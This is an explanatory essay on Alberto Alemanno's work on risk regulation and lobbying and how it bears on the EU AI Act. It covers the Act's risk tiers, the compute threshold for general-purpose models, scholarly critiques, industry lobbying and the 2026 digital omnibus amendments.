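# Alberto Alemanno and the EU AI Act's risk-based approach

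## Who is Alberto Alemanno, and what has he said about the AI Act?

Alberto Alemanno is an Italian legal scholar who teaches European Union law at HEC Paris, a French business school. He studies risk regulation, the law and policy of deciding which hazards to control, on what evidence and at what cost. He also studies lobbying, particularly whose views officials hear when they make such decisions. Both subjects bear on how Europe regulates artificial intelligence. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, follows a risk-based approach, with stricter rules for greater risks.

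It is less clear whether he put that view on record. No dated statement by him assessing the Act has come to light from the period between its proposal in 2021 and its adoption in 2024. His later comments on EU digital law mostly concern how the EU amends its laws and whether it is willing to enforce them against American companies.

### His career

Alemanno was born in Turin in 1975 and took his first law degree there. He then studied at the College of Europe in Bruges and Harvard Law School, and earned a doctorate in international economic law at Bocconi University in Milan. According to HEC Paris' profile *Alberto Alemanno*, he clerked at the Court of Justice of the European Union from 2005 to 2009, and since 2011 he has held HEC's Jean Monnet chair, a teaching post in EU law.

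He founded the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, which Cambridge University Press publishes, and is its editor-in-chief. His books on risk deal with food safety, tobacco, alcohol, disasters and "nudging" (steering people's choices without forbidding any). In 2010, after ash from an Icelandic volcano had grounded flights across Europe, he convened a workshop at HEC on how governments regulate under the threat of a catastrophe. Articles about the AI Act in his journal give their authors' opinions, not necessarily Alemanno's.

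Alemanno also takes part in the lawmaking he studies. He founded The Good Lobby, a non-profit that trains and supports civil society groups in advocacy and presses companies to be more open about their political influence. HEC Paris credits him with a part in dozens of campaigns, such as the one for plain tobacco packaging, and with designing reforms that EU decision-makers later took up, including the drafting of the EU's whistleblower protection directive. He has advised the European Commission, the European Parliament and the World Health Organization. He ran unsuccessfully for the Italian Senate in 2018. A letter on AI signed by The Good Lobby or one of its allies shows that organisation's position, but his own analysis of the law may be narrower or different.

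### How the AI Act came about

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in April 2021, according to *The European Union AI Act*, an assessment by the Brussels think tank Bruegel. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where national ministers sit, then had to agree on a text. Parliament voted on its position in June 2023, with 499 in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions, according to the Euronews programme *Brussels, my love?* (Mc Mahon and Laliberte, 2023).

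Parliament, Council and Commission then negotiated the law's final wording behind closed doors, in what is called a trilogue. They reached a political deal on 8 December 2023, according to Eurac Research's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024, and formal adoption followed in May, as Samila notes in *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, his conversation with Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's chief architect. *The European Union's AI Act*, a sceptical scholarly chapter on the law's design, cites the finished law as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, dated 13 June 2024. Alemanno could therefore have commented on the law for a little over three years while it was still being made.

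### The four risk tiers

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for, and much less by how the software works. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four risk tiers.

The AI Act bans practices that pose an unacceptable risk. One example is social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character and then treating them worse for it in some unrelated part of life. The Commission now counts nine banned practices. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, which lawmakers added later, takes effect in December 2026 and covers AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material.

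Software that sorts CVs for a recruiter falls in the high-risk tier, which covers uses that could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. Such a product is legal, but its maker has to manage its risks, check the quality of the data behind it, keep technical records and build it so that a human can oversee it. Systems enter this tier either as safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as the AI in robot-assisted surgery, or by appearing on the Act's own list of sensitive uses, which includes exam scoring and credit scoring.

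The rules for the lower tiers are much lighter. Charistakis (2025) summarizes them as transparency duties for limited-risk systems and light regulation for minimal-risk ones. A customer-service chatbot is limited-risk, and the main duty is to tell people they are dealing with a machine. A spam filter is minimal-risk, and its maker has to change little. According to the Commission, most AI systems pose limited or no risk, so the heavy duties apply to a fairly small part of the market.

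The Commission draws the tiers as a pyramid, which is a little misleading because a system can be in two of them at once. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants has to meet the high-risk requirements and also tell applicants that they are talking to an AI.

### The separate rules for general-purpose models

The Act's risk tiers depend on how a system is used, which makes them hard to apply to a model with no particular use. The same model can draft a poem, screen job applicants or write software, and its developer may never learn how it is being used. The Act calls this a general-purpose AI model. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for such models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the law was still under negotiation, and by 2023 the negotiators were arguing over what they then called foundation models.

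The Act ended up with a second set of rules alongside the risk tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Providers of the most capable models have further duties because the Act treats those models as a source of systemic risk, its term for large-scale risks that could spread through the whole market or society. They must test the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce these risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

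Which models count as that capable? The Act uses the amount of computation that went into training as a first test. Above 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the law presumes systemic risk. (A floating-point operation is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication.) Developers often estimate the figure with a rule of thumb:

training computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

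Parameters are the adjustable values inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold. Doubling the parameters brings it to 1.8 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold.

A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission, but it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its abilities or how many people use it.

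Parts of the Act have changed since 2024. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, including the AI Act. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) reports that Parliament adopted the part on AI in June 2026, which moved the compliance deadlines for standalone high-risk systems. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects in *The AI Omnibus* that the deal delays important safeguards before they have started to apply and weakens public transparency. These amendments are relevant to Alemanno because the closest he has come to addressing the AI Act is a complaint about omnibus laws.

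### What he has said about the Act

Four web searches, two in English, one in French and one in Italian, found no dated statements by Alemanno on the AI Act from 2021 to 2024, including on its risk tiers or general-purpose models.

That is weak evidence that he kept quiet. According to HEC Paris, he writes for *Le Monde*, *The Guardian*, Bloomberg, Politico Europe and Project Syndicate, among others, and appears on broadcasters including Euronews, BBC World and France 24. The College of Europe, where he is a visiting professor, also lists a column in EUobserver. The four searches did not cover these outlets' archives, the editorials of his own journal or his social media posts, any of which could easily include a paragraph on the December 2023 deal.

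His academic publications are somewhat better evidence. The English and French versions of HEC Paris' *Alberto Alemanno* profile together list about twenty different articles, and no title mentions the AI Act. In 2021 he was writing about citizen participation and Covid certificates. In December 2023, the month of the political deal on the Act, his own journal published his article about protecting future generations. The 2024 titles are about lobbying, strategic lawsuits and the EU's new ethics body. The two articles closest to digital policy, on fake news and on opening up privately held data, both date from 2018, three years before the Commission proposed the Act. The three recent pieces on another faculty page, HEC Paris' *Prof. Alberto Alemanno*, are about European democracy and lobbying.

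But the College of Europe says he has written more than sixty academic articles, so the two lists leave out roughly two thirds of them. Titles also reveal little about what an author mentions in passing. Alemanno probably never made the AI Act a research subject of his own, but the lists don't show whether he ever commented on it.

Alemanno's writing after 2024 is more relevant, but it still doesn't give a verdict on the Act. On 12 November 2025 he published *The Omnibus Road to Constitutional Drift* on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site. In it, he criticises how the Commission uses omnibus acts, which each amend several laws at once. He accepts that the technique is legal in itself and useful for tidying up, but objects that the Commission had begun to use it to change the substance of laws while skipping impact assessments and full public consultations. He doesn't apply this argument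 to the AI Act amendments in the post, though it would fit them well. The six packages he counts as already proposed concern sustainability, investment, agriculture, the single market, defence and chemicals. He mentions "digital regulation" once, in a list of areas where the Commission planned further omnibuses. The term "AI Act" appears on the page only in a comment that a reader left in February 2026.

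He makes the legal case at greater length in a working paper, *The Legality of Omnibus Legislation Under EU Law*. Its test case is the first omnibus of 2025, which reduced companies' duties to report on sustainability and check their supply chains.

Aida Ponce Del Castillo, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, does link Alemanno to the AI amendments. In Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* (2025), she wrote on 3 December that he, Mariniello and the privacy group NOYB "rightly" regard the digital omnibus as a constitutional shift. She gives no title for the text she means. It may be the Verfassungsblog post, where "constitutional drift" is the central phrase, in which case she has applied a general argument to a package he had not yet discussed. Or he may have written about the digital omnibus itself in the three weeks between that post and her article. Until someone identifies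 the text, her sentence is evidence only of how she reads him. Even taken at face value, it concerns the 2025 amendments and doesn't show whether he thought the 2024 law was a good one.

The latest source is an interview Alemanno gave to Feltri (2026) on 30 November 2026, in *Alberto Alemanno*, a podcast of Bocconi University's policy institute. Asked whether the EU has managed to enforce its digital rules under pressure from Washington, Alemanno talks about the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which limits the market power of the largest technology companies.

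## What would his work on risk regulation ask of the Act's tiers and its rules for general-purpose models?

Alemanno is not known to have commented on the risk tiers or on general-purpose models, so the best guide is his writing about laws on other risks. That work is specific enough to apply to the AI Act, but the results are inferences, some of which he might reject.

### The tests in his own writing

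His fullest account of these tests is *Regulating Lifestyles in Europe* (2013), a study of tobacco, alcohol and unhealthy food that he wrote with Amandine Garde, a law professor at Liverpool. They favour strong public health rules, and much of the study explains how to write rules that survive an industry lawsuit.

Alemanno and Garde's central test is proportionality. EU law allows a measure only if it can achieve its aim and no less onerous measure would do the same. The legislature must prove both and justify the limits it sets. Norway, for example, was considering a ban on marketing unhealthy food to children, first proposing an age limit of 18 and then lowering it to 15. Alemanno and Garde prefer a broad ban with the lower limit, which the evidence supported, to one with a higher limit that might fail in court. They warn that one defeat could deter other governments from regulating at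 all.

The evidence need not be conclusive. Lifestyle rules work slowly, and the effect of one rule is hard to separate from the effects of the others. Alemanno and Garde therefore want courts to judge a rule as part of the wider policy, and they welcome the broad discretion that EU judges give lawmakers. Where evidence is thin, they accept a cautious standard that lawmakers can revise later. But they expect judges to look at the evidence. They fault the Court of Justice for upholding the EU's tobacco advertising ban without properly examining the case for it, even though they agree with the result.

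Much of that evidence should come from impact assessments, the studies in which the Commission compares policy options before proposing a law. In *The Better Regulation Initiative at the Judicial Gate* (2009), Alemanno asked what happens if the Commission skips an assessment or does it badly, and who can hold it to its own rules. Part of his answer, in *A Meeting of Minds on Impact Assessment* (2011), is that an assessment can help the parties and judges in a later lawsuit as well as lawmakers. He points to Vodafone, where the Court of Justice upheld EU caps on mobile roaming charges. A later chapter describes the work of policymakers and courts as complementary, a thesis Montin quotes in *How courts can support RIA* (2013).

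Alemanno was still defending these safeguards in February 2026, when he wrote a submission, supported by more than 50 scholars, against a plan that The Good Lobby (2026) says would let the Commission alone decide when evidence and public input matter. According to The Good Lobby's *Academics warn of back door move to institutionalise deregulation* (2026), the signatories want legally binding criteria for when the Commission may skip consultations and impact assessments.

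### Software that ranks job applicants

A company that sells employers software to score CVs and rank applicants must meet the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include checking the data and designing the product for human oversight.

The data checks are plausibly suitable, because software trained on past hiring decisions can copy the prejudices in them. Human oversight is less clearly suitable. In *Risks Without Rights?*, Rangone and Megale (2025) warn that people rely too heavily on a system's output. Their subject is AI in lawmaking, but a recruiter with several hundred CVs to read is under the same temptation. On Alemanno and Garde's approach, this weakness wouldn't by itself make oversight unsuitable, since a court would judge it together with the data checks and existing discrimination law.

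The seller might argue that the Act's duties are unnecessary and that it should only have to tell applicants about the software. That would be cheaper but much less effective, because an applicant can't see how the software treated other applicants. Regular audits of the results would be a more serious alternative, and a good impact assessment would compare them with the Act's duties.

The Act also requires only some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start, a distinction that looks hard to defend. Verfassungsblog (2024) reports that the final negotiations limited this duty to public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or insurance. So a city council that uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants must do the assessment, while a supermarket chain generally need not, even though an applicant could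 lose out on a job either way. Under Alemanno and Garde's test, lawmakers would have to give a reason for the difference.

A lawsuit by the seller would still probably fail. EU judges tend to overturn complex technical choices only for manifest errors, and as of 2013 the Court had never struck down an EU lifestyle measure for violating fundamental rights. Alemanno and Garde also argue that rights can be a "sword" for regulators as well as a "shield" for companies. Here, the applicant's right not to suffer discrimination is a reason for the rules. So the high-risk label is fairly easy to justify, though some of the duties attached to it are open to question.

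### A general-purpose model

Doubling the parameters of the model in the earlier example subjects its developer to the extra duties for systemic risk. Why those duties should begin at 10²⁵ operations is the same kind of question as the one about Norway's age limit.

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) doubts that there is a good justification for the compute threshold the Act uses to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. He notes that risk also depends on a model's design, the quality of its training and how people use it, and that smaller models can be just as risky as larger ones. He attributes the threshold mainly to political lobbying.

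But computation is a practical first filter because developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas they have to test a model to learn what it can do. Developers can also contest the presumption of systemic risk, which makes the rule less onerous for harmless models. The Commission can change the threshold, which fits Alemanno and Garde's view that lawmakers may start with a cautious standard and revise it.

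How lawmakers prepared the rules would probably trouble him more, because one of the most uncertain parts of the law had some of the weakest preparation. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) recounts that lawmakers had designed the law around particular uses. They added these rules late, so the Commission's original impact assessment can't have compared this threshold with others. Rangone and Megale note that Parliament and the Council assess their own substantial amendments only when they consider it appropriate and necessary.

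Alemanno and Garde write that when the EU sets uniform standards that member states can't exceed, it takes on a heavy burden to evaluate the consequences first. A minimum standard lets some countries try stricter rules, and the rest can learn from them. The AI Act leans towards uniformity, so it leaves less room for such experiments.

### Does the Act follow its own method?

Ebers, whose article appeared in the journal Alemanno edits, thinks that risk-based regulation is the right approach to AI and that important parts of the Act depart from it.

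Ebers argues that neither the Act nor its accompanying documents explain how lawmakers chose the high-risk areas. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations while admitting that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and Parliament and the Council then added categories with little or no justification. He also thinks the Act defines AI so broadly that predictable, rule-following software in a high-risk field faces the same duties as machine learning. And because the Act applies on top of older laws, the maker of an AI medical device may have to satisfy two sets of requirements in which the same words have different meanings.

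His objection to the general-purpose category is more basic. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. If a model has no particular use, there is no specific harm whose probability anyone could estimate, so in his view "systemic risk" is a different kind of thing from risk as the Act defines it.

Alemanno and Garde's tests support much of the complaint about evidence. But Ebers also concludes that the risk categories are "largely arbitrary" because they came out of a political compromise, and that doesn't follow. For Alemanno and Garde, deciding which risks a society will accept is partly a social and political judgement, which is one reason they want courts to defer to lawmakers. A compromise is arbitrary only if nobody can give good reasons for it. It is easy to justify treating recruitment as a high-risk use, but harder to justify setting the threshold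 for general-purpose models at exactly 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

Ebers also wants regulators to weigh the benefits of AI as a separate criterion. In his best example, an opaque medical system may diagnose more accurately than one whose reasoning doctors can follow. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer argue that such a benefit outweighs the risk, but he finds it unclear whether the AI Act allows the same argument. His criticism is weaker when applied to the whole Act, because the high-risk tier already allows useful products onto the market and the Commission must consider benefits when it adds a use to the list. Alemanno and Garde's two-part test leaves less scope for considering benefits than Ebers does. Ebers quotes a longer formula from the Court of Justice, under which a rule's disadvantages must also be proportionate to its aims.

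Regulating the models themselves has a reasonable defence. A flaw in one model can spread to thousands of products, and the companies building those products often can't inspect the model, so regulators who wait until each use is known could act too late. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, see the new rules as a shift from reacting to AI towards anticipating it, though they question whether the rules are enforceable and democratically legitimate. Ebers may be right that regulating models is no longer risk-based regulation in the ordinary sense, but that alone doesn't make it a mistake.

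His remedies mostly work within the existing law. The Commission could issue guidelines that reduce the requirements for predictable software. Its delegated powers let it change certain details without a new law, so it could also remove uses from the high-risk list or replace the computation threshold with better measures. He wants every such change to be based on evidence. Technical standards and codes of practice could fill in other details, but resolving some conflicts with older laws would require amending those laws.

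Alemanno might agree with the aims of these remedies but be uneasy about the method, because they give the Commission a lot of influence over what the law means in practice. His 2026 submission objects to the Commission deciding by itself when evidence and consultation are needed. Ebers himself acknowledges concern about the Commission's power to amend the list.

In the first version of the paper, dated 19 June 2024, Ebers thanks CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, for its support, and states that his views rest on independent research. The association publicised the study the next day in *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024), warning of overregulation and unjustified compliance costs. The connection is a good reason to check his claims about burdens, but it doesn't refute them. Addressing some of his criticisms would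 also lead to more regulation. He objects, for instance, that healthcare software outside the high-risk tier is largely unregulated even when it could harm patients.

### Do fixed categories age badly?

Rangone and Megale, writing in the same journal, are more concerned about what the categories leave out. In a traditional risk-based approach, someone assesses each case. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, organisations that handle personal data have to identify the risks themselves. For the AI Act, lawmakers instead sorted uses into categories in advance, and the spread of large language models forced them to reopen the draft before it became law.

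Their main example is AI in lawmaking. The city of Porto Alegre in Brazil approved an ordinance that ChatGPT had written. The Commission uses software to group and summarise comments from public consultations, and a bad grouping could make a minority opinion look like the majority's. The high-risk list doesn't directly mention lawmaking. The Commission can add uses only within areas already on the list, so adding a new area would require amending the Act. A parliament that builds its own system may also fall outside the general-purpose rules, because it isn't supplying the system commercially.

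Rangone and Megale consider a new risk method unrealistic for now. They prefer Commission guidelines and voluntary codes of conduct to national rules, which could differ between countries. But a voluntary code depends on the same parliaments and agencies whose use of AI is the problem.

They show a gap in the list, but under case-by-case assessment the seller of the ranking software would make the first judgement about how risky its product is, and it would profit from a low rating. With a fixed list, nobody has to prove that each new product is dangerous. Alemanno and Garde's approach seems compatible with a list that lawmakers review regularly. Since 2024, lawmakers have added a ninth ban to the Act but also postponed its high-risk deadlines, so revision can weaken protection as well as update it.

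### Can rights come in degrees?

Leufer and Hidvegi (2024) object to the risk-based approach itself in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*. They argue that by moving away from the GDPR's rights-based approach, the Act undermines its own ability to protect human rights. On a rights-based view, people deserve protection because they have rights, however risky lawmakers consider the technology.

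Ebers concedes much of this. He argues that an act either violates a right or it doesn't, whereas risk analysis adds up harms across society, so a good average can hide severe harm to a few people. Suppose the ranking software treats 99% of applicants fairly and rejects the other 1% because of their ethnicity. Everyone in that 1% has suffered discrimination, even though the error rate might look tolerable, and the time the employer saved doesn't make up for it.

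This is a strong argument against using risk scores to excuse violations, but a weaker one against using tiers to decide how many precautions a company must take beforehand. Courts already weigh many rights by degree before reaching a yes-or-no verdict. Alemanno and Garde describe how the law may restrict property, business freedom and commercial expression in proportion to a public aim. A low tier also doesn't make discrimination legal, because discrimination law and the GDPR apply to systems in every tier.

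The objection is stronger when applied to the enforcement of those rights. *The European Union's AI Act* criticises the law for leaving critical regulatory tasks to AI providers without adequate oversight or effective redress. Applicants can ask for an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk systems, but they first have to suspect that something went wrong.

Part of the difficulty comes from the EU's limited powers. Ebers explains that the EU has no general power to harmonise human rights law, so lawmakers based the Act on its power to remove barriers to trade in the single market. Almada and Petit, in *The EU AI Act*, call the result a "medley" of product safety and fundamental rights law that may deliver too little of both. Alemanno and Garde found the same constraint in tobacco law, where health could be a decisive reason for an EU measure as long as the measure also improved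 the single market. Only national governments could restrict cinema and billboard advertising, for example. Alemanno and Garde did not see such fragmentation as a problem, provided the EU and its member states managed it well. They thought the EU could adopt strict tobacco rules within those limits, and they might well say the same about AI.

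## Did industry have more say than the public in writing and enforcing the Act?

Alemanno's most direct remark about the AI Act dates from 12 November 2026, more than two years after its adoption. In *Digital Sovereignty Is About Power, Not Self-Sufficiency*, he writes that the digital omnibus "reopens parts of the digital rulebook including the AI Act", and he treats it as a sign that Europe is divided over how to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. He accepts that the rules may need simplifying. But he thinks that deregulation is no substitute for building European capacity, and that regulating foreign providers can't make Europe independent of them.

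That is mostly a point about industrial policy. He comes closer to discussing procedure in *Codifying Better Regulation* (2026), his February submission to the Commission, where he says the 2025 omnibus packages bypassed standard procedure to reform several fields, including "digital rights". The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, says the digital package contained one proposal on data, privacy and cybersecurity and another on the AI Act. His complaint probably covers both proposals.

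Alemanno is not known to have said who influenced the original law, but the way it was made falls short of his general standard for judging such influence, because companies had far better access to lawmakers than groups speaking for the public did. It is harder to tell how much difference this access made. Companies failed to stop the rules on general-purpose models, though they may have helped to narrow them, and they have since gained a long delay to the high-risk rules.

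### Political equality as a standard

The EU's founding treaty entitles citizens to equal attention from its institutions and requires the Commission to consult the people its proposals would affect. In *Levelling the EU participatory playing field* (2020), Alemanno judges these consultations by the principle of political equality, that citizens should have an equal chance to influence public decisions. He argues that the Commission has changed the format, rationale and legal basis of its consultations, but has never made them equally accessible to everyone affected.

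This failure is easy to miss because anyone may respond to a consultation. The Commission holds more than 100 public consultations a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Is the EU’s consultation process broken?*, where Alemanno complains that the Commission is content to be open to everybody "on paper". A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can pay someone in Brussels to follow a draft law, while an applicant the software rejects may not know it exists, let alone that the Commission wants opinions on it.

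Citizens can also request documents, complain to the European Ombudsman, submit petitions, or use the European Citizens' Initiative, which lets people suggest a new EU law if they collect a million signatures (Alemanno, 2024). While lawmakers were working on the AI Act, campaigners ran an initiative against biometric mass surveillance, such as facial recognition in public places. It closed in 2022 with far fewer than a million signatures.

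One objection to his standard is that the Commission consults partly to learn, and the companies that build AI know a lot about how to test it. It may be sensible for officials to hear mainly from engineers on a technical matter such as the computation threshold, provided they take into account who employs those engineers. But developers have no special expertise in whether the police should scan the faces of a crowd, and political equality matters most for decisions of that kind.

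Alemanno's practical remedy is The Good Lobby. Its training can teach a small charity when to approach a member of the European Parliament (MEP) and what amendment to propose, but it can't provide the staff needed to follow a negotiation for three years.

### Who met the lawmakers

The early consultation looks fairly balanced, at least by the number of responses. Before drafting the Act, the Commission asked for comments on its 2020 white paper on AI. According to the explanatory memorandum to the 2021 proposal, it received 1,215 responses, including 406 from individuals, 352 from companies and business associations, and 160 from civil society, 22 of them from trade unions. Most of the others came from universities and public authorities. These figures don't reflect how long or detailed each response was.

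Private meetings were much less balanced. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that in 2023, the year of the final negotiations, 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI and 66% of MEPs' meetings on the Act were with corporate interests. The chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft all travelled to Europe to meet top policymakers, according to the group's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023).

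These percentages cover only one year of a three-year process, and a courtesy call counts the same as a detailed discussion of the text. They also exclude meetings with national governments, many of which publish little about whom their ministers meet. This gap is serious because the strongest resistance to rules for foundation models came from three national governments.

### The fight over foundation models

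Parliament's June 2023 text would have imposed duties on every provider of a foundation model. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, with no sanctions at first, and that the law regulate only the applications.

Aleph Alpha, an AI developer in Heidelberg, Germany, had been promoting much the same idea. It insisted in its lobby papers that the Act should regulate applications, not models, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which cites documents obtained by the German group LobbyControl. The company's founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the entire German government at a cabinet retreat in August 2023. French, German and Italian officials then met technology companies at a summit in October, after which the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI".

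Mistral, a Paris start-up that was only a few months old, played a similar part in France. Its advisers included Cédric O, the French government's digital minister until 2022, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the Act should regulate products and not the models underlying them. In February 2024, less than three months after the political deal on the Act, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a small investment in it. Critics suspected that Mistral had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. The timing looks bad for Mistral but doesn't prove coordination, since the company was short of computing power and had its own reasons to want both a lighter law and a rich partner.

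Corporate Europe Observatory blames the three governments' resistance on Big Tech's lobbying, but the governments also wanted European AI companies to catch up. DIGITALEUROPE's *Let’s give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), a joint industry statement from late November, noted that only 8% of European companies used AI, against a Commission target of 75% by 2030. It added that barely 3% of the world's AI unicorns (start-ups worth more than a billion dollars) came from the EU. A minister could find those numbers persuasive without being lobbied by Big Tech. Ebers also makes a scholarly case for regulating uses, though in a study that had industry support.

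Civil society groups relied more on public statements. In November 2021, more than 100 organisations, led by the digital rights network EDRi, asked for wider bans, duties on the users of AI systems and ways for people to seek redress. In July 2023, 150 organisations made similar demands of the trilogue negotiators. The Act met some of these demands. Anyone can now complain to a national authority about a breach, and some users must assess the effects on fundamental rights. The campaigners also wanted a complete ban on live facial recognition in public, but the police may still use it under certain conditions.

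The Good Lobby Italia, the Italian branch of Alemanno's organisation, also signed an open letter on AI, in its own name, not his.

### What did the access achieve?

Meetings measure access, not influence. *Towards a permanent citizens' participatory mechanism in the EU* (2022), a European Parliament study of the channels open to citizens, makes a similar distinction by assessing accessibility and effectiveness separately.

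Comparing the final law with what each side had asked for gives a rough estimate of influence. The three governments wanted codes of conduct without initial sanctions, so the industry lost when the Act set binding duties for general-purpose models, backed by fines. But Parliament had wanted every provider of a foundation model to assess and reduce risks, and the Act requires this only of providers whose models pose systemic risk. Only a handful of models were above the computation threshold when the law passed.

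Lobbying may explain part of that narrowing. Lawmakers also had good reasons to spare small developers, so not all of it was a victory for industry.

Defenders of the process also point out that DOT Europe, a trade body for internet companies, disliked the December 2023 deal. This is weak evidence, because a trade body has reason to complain about almost any binding rule, even one its members have already softened.

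### Who enforces the Act?

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models and can demand documents and test a model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities supervise most AI systems, and fines for banned practices can reach 7% of turnover. For most standalone high-risk systems, such as the ranking software, the provider checks its own compliance before selling the product and doesn't need approval from an outside body.

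Companies also have a say in what compliance means. The AI Office brought together developers, academics and civil society groups to draft a code of practice for general-purpose models. The Act's rules for these models began to apply in August 2025. During the drafting, Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers who had helped shape the Act feared the Commission would water it down under pressure from American technology companies and the Trump administration. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that Big Tech had "structural advantages" from early on, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. For instance, model developers had their own workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups. There is a practical case for these workshops, since developers know how the models work and would have to follow the code. The final version, published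 in July 2025, was still demanding enough that Meta refused to sign it.

The Act also contains one provision close to Alemanno's idea of political equality. It creates an advisory forum whose membership must be balanced between commercial and non-commercial interests, but the forum can only give advice.

### What the digital omnibus changed

The AI part of the digital omnibus is now law. Parliament adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026). EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave its final approval in June.

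The main change is the delay. Standalone high-risk systems now have until December 2027 to comply, and high-risk AI inside regulated products has until August 2028, according to the Korean journalist 송 (2026) in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*. The original deadline for standalone systems was August 2026, so the seller of the ranking software has sixteen more months to comply, and job applicants wait that much longer for the protections.

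The Commission had also proposed loosening some duties. Under the Act, a provider can argue that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk, but must still register it in an EU database. In an article for Social Europe, Ponce Del Castillo criticised the Commission's plan to drop that requirement. She also objected to replacing companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage that understanding.

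Campaigners also see the influence of large companies in the package. In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl drew a parallel between it and Big Tech's interests, according to Agence Europe's *Two European NGOs denounce stranglehold of US giants behind digital simplification ‘omnibus’*. But smaller European companies wanted relief as well, and the technical standards they needed in order to comply were late.

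Industry didn't get everything it asked for. As the trilogue began, BSA (2026), a software trade association, urged negotiators to return to the ambition of the Commission's proposal, warning that the exercise would otherwise fall short. Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the final changes "more cosmetic than real" on Verfassungsblog. The delay is still valuable to companies that would otherwise have had to comply, which costs €29,300 a year for each system according to an estimate cited by 송.

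Alemanno had been criticising omnibus laws since at least February 2025, when his commentary *The dark side of European Union deregulation* (2025) appeared. The safeguards he proposes in *Codifying Better Regulation* (2026) include a real connection between the measures in a package, stricter procedures, and separate treatment of technical simplifications and policy reversals. The AI omnibus meets the first of these reasonably well because it deals almost entirely with one law. It differs in this from the laws combining unrelated provisions that the Romans banned in 98 BC, a precedent he cites on Verfassungsblog (2025).

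The preparation of the AI amendments is easier to criticise. The Commission held a four-week call for evidence but no full impact assessment, and the Jacques Delors Centre argues that impact assessments and public consultation should have come first. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman found maladministration in similar shortcuts taken to prepare another omnibus, as The Good Lobby notes. Parliament's large majority gives the AI amendments democratic backing, but MEPs might have decided differently with better evidence.

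### Pressure from Washington

The American government has also pressed the EU to relax its digital rules. *Thrown under the omnibus*, an analysis by the European foreign policy think tank ECFR, describes how US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick dismissed the digital omnibus in November 2025 and made tariff relief depend on further concessions. ECFR argues that the omnibus will leave the EU less able to resist such demands.

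In his interview with Feltri a year later, Alemanno said that Trump's return to the White House had a "chilling effect" on DG Competition and DG CONNECT, the Commission departments responsible for competition and digital policy. He meant mainly the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which he said entered into force at that moment. Both had in fact applied in full since early 2024, but the Commission had not yet imposed any fines under them.

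Alemanno rejects the claim that the EU has enforced nothing. He cites an investigation of Google that could end in a record fine, although he says the institutions are delaying it for tactical reasons while Big Tech and the American Chamber of Commerce lobby against a decision. Other cases support him. In 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, and X €120 million under the Digital Services Act.

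Alemanno thinks Europe's reliance on American technology is the deeper obstacle. He writes in his November commentary that American companies hold about 70% of Europe's cloud market and European ones 15%. When Washington imposed sanctions on judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court, some of them lost bank cards and digital accounts. Even W Social, a would-be European alternative to X, has to rely on some American technology. He therefore doubts that the EU will use its full powers in day-to-day decisions, because "the dependence is too significant". Brazil showed that a government can go further when it blocked X in 2024. The block lasted more than a month, not the 24 hours he mentions.

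His reasoning would also apply to the AI Act. The AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, and many of the companies it supervises most closely are American. The Commission gained the power to fine them only four months ago, so it is too early to tell whether officials will hold back.

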